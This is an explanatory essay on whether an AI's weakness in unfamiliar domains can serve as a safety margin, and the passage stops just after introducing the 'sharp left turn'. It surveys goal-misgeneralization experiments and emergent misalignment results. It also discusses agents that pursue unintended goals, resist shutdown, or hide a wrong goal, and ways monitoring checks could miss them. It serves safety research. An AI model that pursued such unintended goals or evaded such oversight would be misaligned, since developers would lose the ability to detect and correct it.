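# Weakness in Unfamiliar Domains as a Safety Margin against Misaligned AI

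## Robust abilities and robust goals are two different things

A misaligned AI pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended. Whether it does serious harm depends on its abilities as well as its goal. It has to be competent enough to carry out what the goal requires and, if people would stop it on learning what it was doing, to hide that too. But AI systems tend to do worst in unfamiliar domains, meaning kinds of task or situation that training barely covered or didn't cover at all. That weakness might work as a safety margin, because a misaligned AI could fail at the harmful act or fail in a way that reveals its goal.

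The idea depends on the difference between how well an AI's abilities hold up in new situations and how well its goal does. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, drew this distinction in 2018 and 2019 and soon began testing it on trained agents.

### Training and what lies beyond it

Engineers choose a score for a modern AI system, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs score well, so no one writes out its behavior rule by rule. In reinforcement learning, which most of the early experiments on this subject used, the system acts in an environment and the score is a reward that depends on what happens. The range of situations the system meets during training is its training distribution. Distribution shift occurs when the situations it meets later differ from those. For example, a robot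 that learned to clean in one apartment building undergoes distribution shift when its owner moves it to another, where the doorways have raised thresholds and the tenants keep potted plants.

An AI can learn the wrong goal because its training score poorly captured what its developers wanted. This can also happen when the score was right but the training situations were too uniform to distinguish the intended goal from others. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward, so training cannot favor either. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two agents would go to different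 places.

A wrong goal can affect an AI's behavior even in familiar situations. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* argues that human graders may not recognize aligned behavior, and so may reward an AI for telling them what they most want to hear. In that case, training selects for the wrong thing from the start. Distribution shift matters because it can cause a previously unobservable difference in goals to show up in behavior.

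Most of this work uses "goal" in a minimal sense. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a system's behavior as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing some task well. The system doesn't need to desire the goal or represent it internally. The paper also provisionally defines a system as capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with training a system from scratch. An AI can therefore have a capability that it does not currently display. Hubinger and colleagues studied a narrower case, in which a trained model itself searches through possible plans for ones that score highly on an objective it represents internally. The distinction between abilities and goals came out of that work, though it applies more widely.

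### Two axes of robustness

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed splitting robustness into two kinds. Capability robustness is how well an AI's ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, survives distribution shift. Alignment robustness is how well the AI keeps pursuing the intended goal under that shift. Engineers usually treat robustness as one quantity, the drop in performance when a system faces unfamiliar conditions. Mikulik developed the idea of splitting it with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger.

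The cleaning robot can show all four combinations. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a robot that optimizes the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. While it trains, the easiest dust to get is on the floor, so it cleans well and scores well. Then it comes across a richer supply, the soil in a potted plant. Put a robot of that kind beside one that really does aim at clean floors, and move both into the new building:

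| | The robot aims at clean floors | The robot aims at dust in its bag |
|---|---|---|
| **Its abilities carry over** | It finds its way around the new rooms and cleans them. | It finds its way around the new rooms and empties the flowerpots. |
| **Its abilities break down** | It jams against a raised threshold. The floors stay dirty. | It jams against the same threshold. The floors stay dirty and the plants survive. |

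The jammed robots look identical from the hallway, but one is misaligned and is harmless only because it cannot get over a strip of wood.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the term capability misgeneralization for a system that acts incompetently outside its training distribution, and goal misgeneralization for one that competently pursues an unintended goal there. The jammed robots are cases of capability misgeneralization, and the flowerpot robot is a case of goal misgeneralization. The best-known laboratory example of goal misgeneralization comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), in which a video-game agent trained to collect a coin cleared every obstacle and ran past the coin.

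Mikulik matched his two failure modes to "benign" and "malign" failure, terms the alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced in 2018. In a benign failure, the system meets something new, cannot handle it and performs badly. In a malign failure, the system still behaves intelligently but does something actively bad. Mikulik thought malign failures were more dangerous in general, since a sufficiently capable agent might obstruct people who try to shut it down. He added that the agent's abilities would have to extend to situations in which people are trying to do so. Langosco and colleagues wrote that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

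The table is an idealization. Researchers disagree about whether abilities and goals fail independently, and nobody has a standard way to measure the two axes. Robustness as a single quantity has a clear metric, the difference in score between familiar and unfamiliar situations. Mikulik admitted that his two-axis version had nothing comparable. A reader, William_S, suggested using the system's behavior in the unfamiliar setting to infer what reward it seems to pursue, then training a fresh system on that reward and counting the steps it needs to do equally well. A large count would indicate that the original system had kept considerable ability. But the method depends on inferring the reward correctly, which is difficult because a system pursuing one goal incompetently can look like it is competently pursuing another.

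A robot that is stuck differs in practice from one that is digging up the plants, even though there may turn out to be no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness as systems improve. A commenter under *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a post that collects the field's definitions, objected to drawing the line because they expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model size.

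### When more robustness makes things worse

Mikulik argued that capability robustness is good only so far as alignment robustness matches it, and that for some systems people might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. If robustness were a single quantity rather than two, more of it would always be welcome.

A little arithmetic makes the point exact. Suppose that an AI in an unfamiliar domain reaches whatever it aims at with probability q, and otherwise flounders. Write v(goal) for the value to people of its reaching its goal, and v(confusion) for the value of its floundering. Then

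expected value = q × v(goal) + (1 − q) × v(confusion)

Suppose a misaligned AI has v(goal) = −100 and v(confusion) = −5. These numbers are invented, and only their order matters. If q = 0.2, the expected value is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × (−5) = −24. A more robust system with q = 0.9 has an expected value of −90.5, which is almost four times as bad. For an aligned AI whose success is worth +100, the same increase in q raises the expected value from 16 to 89.5.

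Developers usually do not know which of these systems they have. If p is the chance that the goal is wrong, the average value of success is 100 × (1 − p) − 100 × p. Raising q replaces confusion with success, so it helps when this average is greater than −5, the value of confusion. That is true for any p below 52.5 percent. If success at the wrong goal is instead worth −10,000, as a crude stand-in for catastrophe, the threshold falls to about 1 percent. The case for preferring an incompetent AI is therefore much stronger where the worst outcome is extreme, even if a wrong goal is fairly unlikely.

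Shah and colleagues measured a case of the misaligned half of this calculation. Their agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order in a simulated 3D world, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each incorrect one. In training it often had a partner bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it past every obstacle and accumulated negative reward. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. So v(confusion) was about zero in that world and v(goal) was well below zero, and the agent's skill at getting around made the loss possible.

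The same thing can happen inside a system that plans ahead. Ngo and colleagues described a planner with two learned parts, one that predicts the result of each action and one that estimates the reward for that result. Better predictions reduce incompetent behavior, but if the reward estimates are systematically wrong, better predictions also make the planner more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, the dust-collecting robot would reach the flowerpots sooner with a more accurate floor plan.

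How far this goes at high levels of ability is partly a theoretical question. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observed that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, and that developers can typically repair the objective. They argued that this changes once capabilities are sufficiently advanced, and gave formal conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe. They start with an objective that people specified imperfectly, whereas Mikulik started with one that training had left undetermined. The source of the wrong goal doesn't affect the arithmetic, which depends on whether v(goal) is below v(confusion).

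Floundering sometimes does more harm than competently pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose training has left a surgical robot with the goal of finishing operations quickly, so that patients get rougher stitches and a longer recovery, an outcome we value at −30. If the robot becomes confused halfway through an incision, the patient may die, which we value at −100. Now q = 0.2 gives −86 and q = 0.9 gives −37, so greater competence helps even though the goal is wrong. Christiano's word "benign" describes how a failure comes about, and a benign failure in an operating room or at the controls of a power grid can be a disaster. The formula also leaves out outcomes between success and floundering, such as the damage an AI may do by carrying a harmful plan halfway.

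### Using the gap

A misaligned AI may be less capable in the domains that matter than it would need to be to cause a catastrophe or stay hidden there. This gap can be called its capability margin, and the proposal is to use it for safety in two ways. The first is detection. When the AI attempts something harmful or deceptive and fails, people see what it was attempting and learn that its goal is wrong. A failed or limited harmful act that alerts people to a greater danger is a warning shot. People can also provoke failures on purpose with adversarial inputs, which are inputs or opponents' strategies chosen to make a system fail. The second is limitation. An AI that cannot do what a catastrophe would require cannot cause one, whether or not anyone has discovered its goal.

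Both forms, detection and limitation, are useful only if the goal is wrong. If the goal is the intended one, there is nothing to detect, and every alarm is a false one that someone has to investigate. Limitation then only reduces useful work, by the difference between 89.5 and 16 in the figures above.

Limitation and detection also both require the AI to lack ability in the dangerous domain, but to different degrees. Limitation works best when the AI is thoroughly incompetent there. Detection requires an AI that is competent enough to make a recognizable attempt but not to finish it or cover it up, since the owner of a robot that jams in the hallway learns nothing about what it would do to flowerpots. Some kinds of incompetence can even hide a bad goal. Hubinger and colleagues described a robot whose goal is to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence, and which mistakenly believes that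 vacuuming up dirt destroys it. This mistake makes the robot clean well and look aligned, but it will stop cleaning once it learns that the dirt still exists.

Weakness is also hard to test for on dangerous inputs, where it would matter. *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats the central problem as the step from safe inputs, where developers can check whether an AI follows instructions, to dangerous ones. An AI that seems weak on safe inputs may not be weak on dangerous ones. It may also seem weak only because of poor elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do.

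Finally, people have to recognize the gap and act on it in time. For detection, this includes knowing what to do next. Shah and colleagues recommended monitoring AI systems in use to catch goal misgeneralization before it becomes catastrophic, and noted that developers would still have to work out how to change or retrain the system afterwards. For limitation, it means knowing when the AI has left familiar ground. In the discussion under *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, a commenter proposed making the loss of ability automatic. A second program tries to compress a factory robot's sensor data into the patterns of its training data. If the robot goes after a dropped part and opens the emergency exit, the sensor data from the daylight and open sky will not compress, and a simpler controller stops the robot. Another participant replied with a case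 this check could miss. Someone installs a new machine with its own AI on the factory floor. The robot never trained alongside another AI, so this is a real distribution shift and could bring out a wrong goal. But the new machine may look enough like the rest of the factory to compress well, in which case the robot keeps working.

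## How to tell incompetence from a wrong goal

People can use an AI's weakness as a safety margin only if they can tell whether a failure comes from incompetence or a wrong goal. A cleaning robot that has stopped in a hallway may be lost, or it may have reached the place it was heading for. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure either axis of robustness. Researchers have since proposed several measures, but each depends on an outside assumption, such as which goals the system could have or how well it would pursue them.

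### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues gave the first formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which they based on a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). An observer can describe a system as a device by stating a rule that turns its inputs into outputs, such as "turn right when there is a wall in front". The observer can also describe it as an agent by naming a goal and predicting that the system will do what serves that goal. Both descriptions suit a thermostat about equally well. For a neural network that plays Go, the goal of winning is a far shorter description than a list of the network's parameters.

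The calculation compares how probable the observed behavior would be under each description. The observer does not know which goal or which rule is the right one, and so averages over all the candidates, weighting each by how likely it seemed beforehand. These averages are the agent mixture and the device mixture:

p(agent) = sum over goals of [prior weight of the goal × probability of the behavior given that goal]

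p(device) = sum over rules of [prior weight of the rule × probability of the behavior given that rule]

Suppose a system in a corridor chooses between left and right ten times, going right nine times and left once. If it is an agent, its goal is beforehand equally likely to be at either end, and it steps towards that goal with probability 0.9. The only alternative considered is a device that picks each direction with probability 0.5. An agent with its goal on the right would produce this exact sequence with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.0387. If the goal is on the left, the probability is close to zero, so the average for an agent is about 0.0194. The device would produce the sequence with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. An agent is therefore about 20 times as likely as the device to produce this sequence.

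With five steps each way, the probability under the agent mixture falls to 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, about 0.0000059, and the odds of "agent" are about 0.006 to 1. The odds favor "device" by about 4 to 1 when seven of the ten steps go the same way, and "agent" by about 2 to 1 when eight do.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a system in an unfamiliar environment earns low reward by the developers' measure, and the agent mixture on average gives its behavior a higher probability than the device mixture does. If the reward is low but the device mixture gives the higher probability, the failure is one of capability. The same calculation also ranks the possible goals. After nine steps to the right, for example, the right-hand goal is about 43 million times as probable as the left-hand one.

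Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation on a triangle they steered around a grid with four colored balloons. A straight run to the magenta balloon favored "agent" by about 940 to 1, and 25 steps in circles overwhelmingly favored "device". The calculation still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so it can detect a goal that a system pursues rather badly. It gave a random walk of 100 steps a probability of only 0.92 of being a device, because neither description fitted the walk well.

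The result depends heavily on which goals are on the list. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. With only fixed goals on the list, the device description was strongly favored. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for a change of goal partway, the agent description was favored by an enormous margin. The same happens in the corridor. A system that strictly alternates left and right makes five steps each way, so the odds are about 165 to 1 that it is a device. If "alternate" is added as a third goal, with all three equally likely, the same ten steps favor "agent" by about 119 to 1. An observer who has not thought of the system's real goal will think the system is confused, which is the more dangerous mistake if confusion is supposed to be the harmless kind of failure.

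Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They constructed four kinds of path, each imitating a way a trained system might behave. In the table, a lower number in the middle columns means the description fits the path better.

| Path | −log p(agent) | −log p(device) | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
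| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition sorted all four paths correctly, though the researchers had designed them to fit the categories. They acknowledged that useful prior weights over goals are generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments. For their trained game-playing agents, they proposed a plausible goal based on the agents' behavior.

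### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues describe those agents as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The agents played modified versions of games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generates new levels automatically, so an agent has to learn general skills instead of memorizing a route. Each agent received only the pixels on the screen as input and trained on 100,000 levels.

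In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. In the test levels it was at a random reachable spot, and the agent generally ran past it to the end. The researchers used two simple counts in place of much of the formal definition. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin and reached the end on levels where the coin had been moved.

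An agent can hit a coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often a player would miss an invisible coin. Even the agent that had never seen a coin out of place missed it less often than that, so it did not ignore coins completely. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably, and randomizing more levels helped further. Other researchers have since used CoinRun to study agents that ask for help.

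The large effect of 2 percent suggests that the original training contained little evidence about the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that pursuing the wrong goal is nearly optimal on average when situations that distinguish the two goals are rare in training. If the coin were out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignored it would lose at most a hundredth of a point per level on average. The paper therefore tests training methods that look for the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Safety tests have the same problem as training, because a high average score is almost no evidence about the goal unless the test contains enough levels that distinguish the candidate goals.

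The next two experiments used mazes. In the first, a mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained more agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner, which made "go to the corner" an imperfect rule. These agents still followed the rule unless the region was quite large.

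In the second maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line at a random position, so the agent could not learn to go to a fixed location instead. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. Apart from sometimes getting stuck in a corner, the agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to it. Whether this was a wrong goal depends on whether the developers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the training reward was the same for both.

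In the last game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to gather them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the corner of the screen. Together with the rest of its play, this is further evidence that the agent was seeking keys, because an agent that sought only chests would have had no reason to chase a picture of a key. Seen alone, the same behavior would look like simple confusion.

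The agent trained on CoinRun is hard to describe as having a single goal. Its training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far, even though this took it away from the place the critic rated highest. The actor's moves fit the goal "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall", neither of which was the developers' goal.

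### Plotting preference against skill

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the software in the original yellow gem experiment shrank the image before the agent saw it, which made lines invisible about half of the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may therefore have preferred gems partly because it often couldn't see lines. They built a simpler maze without this difference, and the first agent they trained there still preferred the gem.

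They then trained over 1,000 agents and plotted each by preference and skill. Preference was the share of tests in which the agent reached one object before the other. Skill was the average number of steps it took to reach either, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Even a skilled agent stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time on its way to the real one, so they treated a share of 80 percent as a full preference. This comes close to the measurement that Mikulik lacked, but only for a maze small enough that the researchers could list everything worth going to.

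In the first 100 runs, most agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When a green line replaced the red one, many preferred the line. A screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light, and the agents received each color as a separate grid of numbers, called a channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that an agent learns to find the yellow line mainly through either the red or the green channel, and that which one it uses is arbitrary. The channel varied between agents whose training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of levels. We may therefore learn little about one agent by testing another from the same training procedure. Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

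In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether such preferences are consistent with one another. They trained 108 agents to find objects with a certain shape and color in a maze. They trained most agents first on one object and then on another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first and how often it reached neither, so that they would not mistake a loss of ability for a preference.

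For each agent they gave every object a score, and predicted the chance of choosing A over B from the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent picks A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over C 73 percent of the time, the formula predicts that it will pick A over C about 88 percent of the time. There would be no reason to expect an erratic system's choices to fit this pattern. The researchers used the scores to predict the more popular object in pairs they had held back, and were right for 89.73 percent of those pairs. Training had not required the agents to be so consistent about objects they had never seen together.

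Agents kept goals from the first stage of training after the second, even when those goals involved features that no longer earned reward. These agents favored shape over color, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. The early experiments showed that skilled agents can pursue unintended goals, and later ones reproduced this result many times. The unintended goal an agent learns depends on how the image is rendered, the agent's training history and sometimes chance.

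### Abilities that a little tuning brings out

Shah and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization as a case where a system in a new setting has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior fits some other goal and not the intended one. Langosco and colleagues had not included the requirement about capabilities, which excludes a system that pursues the wrong goal because the right one is beyond its abilities.

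Their definition of a capability is whatever quick tuning brings out, so a failed attempt shows only that the system did not do the task with its present training and prompt. To support the claim that it cannot do the task, a tester would have to show that neither better prompts nor a little more training produces the ability. For example, the agent got stuck when the researchers flipped its view upside down. If a few minutes of practice with flipped images got it moving again, it would by this definition have been capable of navigating with a flipped view from the start.

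This means that a weakness observed and treated as a safety margin may exist only in the current version of the system. The ability developers measure also depends on how they set up the test. But the definition sets no limit on how quick the tuning has to be. A system that needs a hundredth of the training a new one would need plausibly had the ability already, while one that needs half may have learned it from the tuning.

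A wrong goal can easily look like incompetence. In one experiment, researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which it had to evaluate expressions such as j + o − 6. Every expression had exactly two unknown values, and the model asked the user for each before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and after the user said 6, it correctly answered 8. This behavior fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which was also consistent with all ten samples.

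In another example, an agent in a grid world earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around. In later games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Shah and colleagues compared it with an agent trained on the long games and with one that moved at random. Once the monsters were gone, the agent trained on long games collected shields at about the random rate. The behavior of the agent trained on short games fell between that and a permanent preference for shields, so its goal was a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no verdict would have missed.

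Incompetence can also hide an agent's goal. A third agent earned reward for chopping trees, which regrew faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both required it to get better at chopping. The two goals led to different behavior only after it became good enough to cut down nearly every tree. Before then, an observer could not have used any of these methods to tell which goal it had.

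### Inferring the goal from behavior

William_S suggested, under Mikulik's note, measuring how much training a fresh system needs to catch up. This method depends on inferring the right reward from behavior, and another commenter gave a case where the inferred reward would be wrong. Many robots plan by searching for a good sequence of movements. On a hard task, the search can get stuck on a poor plan, and the robot then does badly by the reward its engineers wrote. An algorithm that assumes the robot plans well will infer a different reward that makes the poor plan look ideal. Its conclusion would be that the robot is competent and has a strange goal, which the engineers could see is false by checking their own code.

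Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They studied AI systems that try to learn what humans want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any system. They split behavior into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes the system's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior. They first proved that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior. One such planner produces the observed behavior whatever reward function it receives. Watching for longer does not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the system would do in every state.

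A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then listed three explanations that fit any behavior at all:

- The system has no preferences and just behaves this way.
- It values doing exactly what it does in each situation, and always takes the option with the highest immediate reward.
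- It disvalues doing exactly what it does, and always takes the option with the lowest.

A few lines of code can turn any correct explanation into one of these three, by computing the behavior and then wrapping it in a trivial planner or reward. So in any reasonable programming language, all three are about as short as the shortest explanation. They also argued, without proof, that the explanation people would find sensible is longer, because it has to record in detail how and where the system's planning goes wrong.

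Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. A system that skillfully seeks something behaves just like one that seeks its opposite and always gets it wrong. In the corridor example, suppose an agent is equally likely beforehand to be competent or perverse, and a perverse agent steps away from its goal with probability 0.9. Nine steps to the right still favor "agent" over "device" by about 20 to 1, but the odds between the two goals are now even. They were 43 million to 1 before because we assumed that agents usually step towards their goal.

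The behavior of the agent that followed the "anti-expert" into negative reward also has two interpretations. Shah and colleagues describe the agent as skillfully pursuing the goal of following its partner. But an agent that aimed to visit the spheres in the right order, and unshakably believed that its partner knew that order, would make the same moves. On the second interpretation, the agent fails because it lacks ability, since it does not learn from the negative rewards it can see.

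A commenter who defended Mikulik's distinction replied that the theorem rules out only the naive method, which relies on behavior with no further assumptions, and that "we have additional information all the time". People can often tell when someone fails through incompetence, and researchers can experiment with prompts and fine-tuning. Armstrong and Mindermann had similarly argued that because people regularly judge each other's preferences and often agree, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Their paper calls these normative assumptions and proposes finding a minimal set and building them in.

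The reply is stronger for AI systems than for people. Developers know what a system was trained on, and they can copy it, change its surroundings and retrain it. Two systems with identical behavior can respond differently to the same hour of tuning, so the tuning test uses information that the observer in the theorem lacks, although interpreting the response still takes judgment. The theorem therefore does not refute Mikulik's distinction, but it does rule out measuring both axes from behavior alone.

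In practice the extra information may not be enough. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, observed that the two failures are often hard to distinguish, because a wrong goal can itself produce incompetence at the intended task. Her example is an image classifier that learned to associate rulers with malignant tumors, since doctors tend to photograph a worrying growth beside a ruler. Because it relies on rulers, it diagnoses poorly on more varied pictures. The tuning test would at least show whether the classifier had learned to recognize malignancy. If tuning on a small set of ruler-free pictures made it accurate, it already had that ability and was applying a different criterion. A need for full retraining would mean it had never learned to do so.

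Hadshar also noted that researchers could observe only what the systems did and could not conclusively show that any of them had learned a goal. Victoria Krakovna, one of the researchers she drew on and a co-author of the paper by Shah and colleagues, said that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic. This objection matters more for predicting what an agent would do with much greater abilities than for predicting its next move. An agent with the rule "move right" will run past the coin whether or not anyone calls that rule a goal. But if the agent is only following a heuristic, there is less reason to expect it to find clever new ways of getting to the right than if it had a goal.

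### Two scores for language models

Researchers can't use a maze to test whether a language model that answers questions is still functioning, so they have looked for other signs. In studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly much more widely, they grade each answer for coherence as well as alignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. The researchers discarded answers below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment.

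On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, and the original model gave practically none. A control experiment tested whether the training had simply damaged the model. It used examples in which the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers, so exposure to bad code alone does not explain the result.

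The second score showed that some early cases were less clear. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that an open model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the insecure code, gave misaligned answers 6 percent of the time and coherent ones only 67 percent of the time. With a third of its output incoherent, that model had partly broken down. When they fine-tuned models on harmful medical, financial and sporting advice instead, up to 40 percent of the answers were misaligned and 99 percent were coherent. Such a model still uses language well while giving answers that work against the user, so it is much more like the flowerpot robot than the one stuck in the hallway.

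However, coherence is a weak proxy for capability robustness. It measures whether an answer makes sense, and a model can write a clear plan for a crime that it would fail to carry out. A low alignment score with high coherence is good evidence that the model has not simply broken down. But to find out how much harm it could do, testers would have to give it the task itself, along with the tuning and tools that might bring out the ability.

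## Whether abilities outlast goals in new situations

A misaligned AI would be least dangerous if its competence failed at the same point as its alignment. Any system far enough from its training to lose the intended goal would be too incompetent to pursue another one. The cleaning robot might jam in the new building, but it would not empty the flowerpots there. People would also have less need to work out whether a failure came from incompetence or a wrong goal, since failures in unfamiliar surroundings would all come from incompetence.

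### The Aligned or Benign Conjecture

The participant who opened the discussion in *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* described the Aligned or Benign Conjecture, which concerns machine learning agents whose training score rewards the intended behavior. According to the conjecture, if a situation is too unfamiliar for such an agent to stay aligned, the agent won't act intelligently there either. The participant found this plausible but suspected that whether it holds depends on the context.

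The conjecture rephrases an argument Christiano made in 2018. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect the score, and nudges each number in the direction that improves it. If part of the network does nothing on the training examples, changing that part doesn't affect the score, so training cannot make it intelligent. A malign failure, unlike a benign one, requires intelligence, so Christiano concluded that it must come from parts of the model that were active in training but behave badly under different conditions.

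To reach the conjecture from this argument, we must also assume that those parts work properly only in situations like the training ones. In a new situation, they would then either work as before or not work at all. Christiano did not make this assumption. He used his argument to give hope to researchers who inspect a model's internals, since they could look for the machinery behind a malign failure while the model runs on ordinary training data.

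A reply to the conjecture, apparently from Christiano himself, begins "I definitely don't believe this!" The writer agrees that any working cognitive machinery must do its job during training, and expects it to keep doing that job afterwards. But in a new situation the machinery may serve a different goal, even one unrelated to the training score. A route planner, for example, finds short paths to whatever destination it is given. If another part of the robot responds to the new building by supplying flowerpots as destinations, the planner runs exactly as it did in training and takes the robot to the flowerpots.

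The participant who proposed the conjecture had noticed a similar gap. A network may contain parts that are very good at particular tasks, and a situation that is new to the agent may not be new to those parts. An agent that fights in an army might defect in unfamiliar surroundings but keep its fighting skills. The CoinRun agent is a simple but real counterexample, because it ran past the moved coin using jumps it had practiced in training.

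The conjecture is false as a general rule, and no single quantity measures how far a situation is from an AI's training. Flipping the view of Shah and colleagues' agent changed everything it saw and left it stuck. Pairing the agent with an "anti-expert" changed only whether its partner was worth following, and the agent could still get around. Developers who want an AI to stop in unfamiliar situations would have to design it to do so, since they cannot count on confusion to stop it.

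Another participant suggested that it is better to think about the abstractions a model relies on, which may fail as soon as the model encounters situations outside its training set or may hold for a while longer. The abstractions behind its alignment could fail before or after those behind its important abilities. For example, a robot could lose the ability to climb stairs long before it stopped aiming at clean floors. We need some further reason to expect either abilities or goals to last longer.

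### A better model of the world with the same wrong goal

One reason comes from the planner Ngo and colleagues described, which has separate parts for prediction and reward. Their working example is PlaNet, a 2018 agent that generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the expected reward along the way and refines its choice of sequence.

Suppose the dust-collecting robot expects to collect 10 grams of dust if it vacuums the floor and 50 grams if it tips over a flowerpot. It has never handled a flowerpot, so it estimates only a 10 percent chance of tipping one. Trying would yield an expected 0.1 × 50 = 5 grams, so the robot vacuums the floor. After learning more about how pots tip, it raises its estimate to 60 percent. The expected yield is now 30 grams, so it tries to tip the flowerpot. Its reward estimates have not changed. The robot's poor model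 of the world had kept the wrong goal from affecting its behavior, and improving that model removed the protection.

Experience in the new building would also correct the robot's predictions but not its goal. If the robot pushes a pot and the pot stays upright, the result contradicts its prediction, and it can learn from the difference. If the pot falls and the bag fills with soil, as the robot expected, it observes nothing that conflicts with its goal unless someone steps in, for example by giving it a penalty.

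The example depends on that separation. Many trained systems are a single network with no explicit planner. How far such systems plan implicitly towards goals they represent is an important open question, according to Ngo and colleagues. If a network's knowledge and goals are not separate, improving one may change the other.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares made a much more general case that abilities outlast goals. He expects that some AI's abilities will eventually carry over so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment will not carry over with them. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

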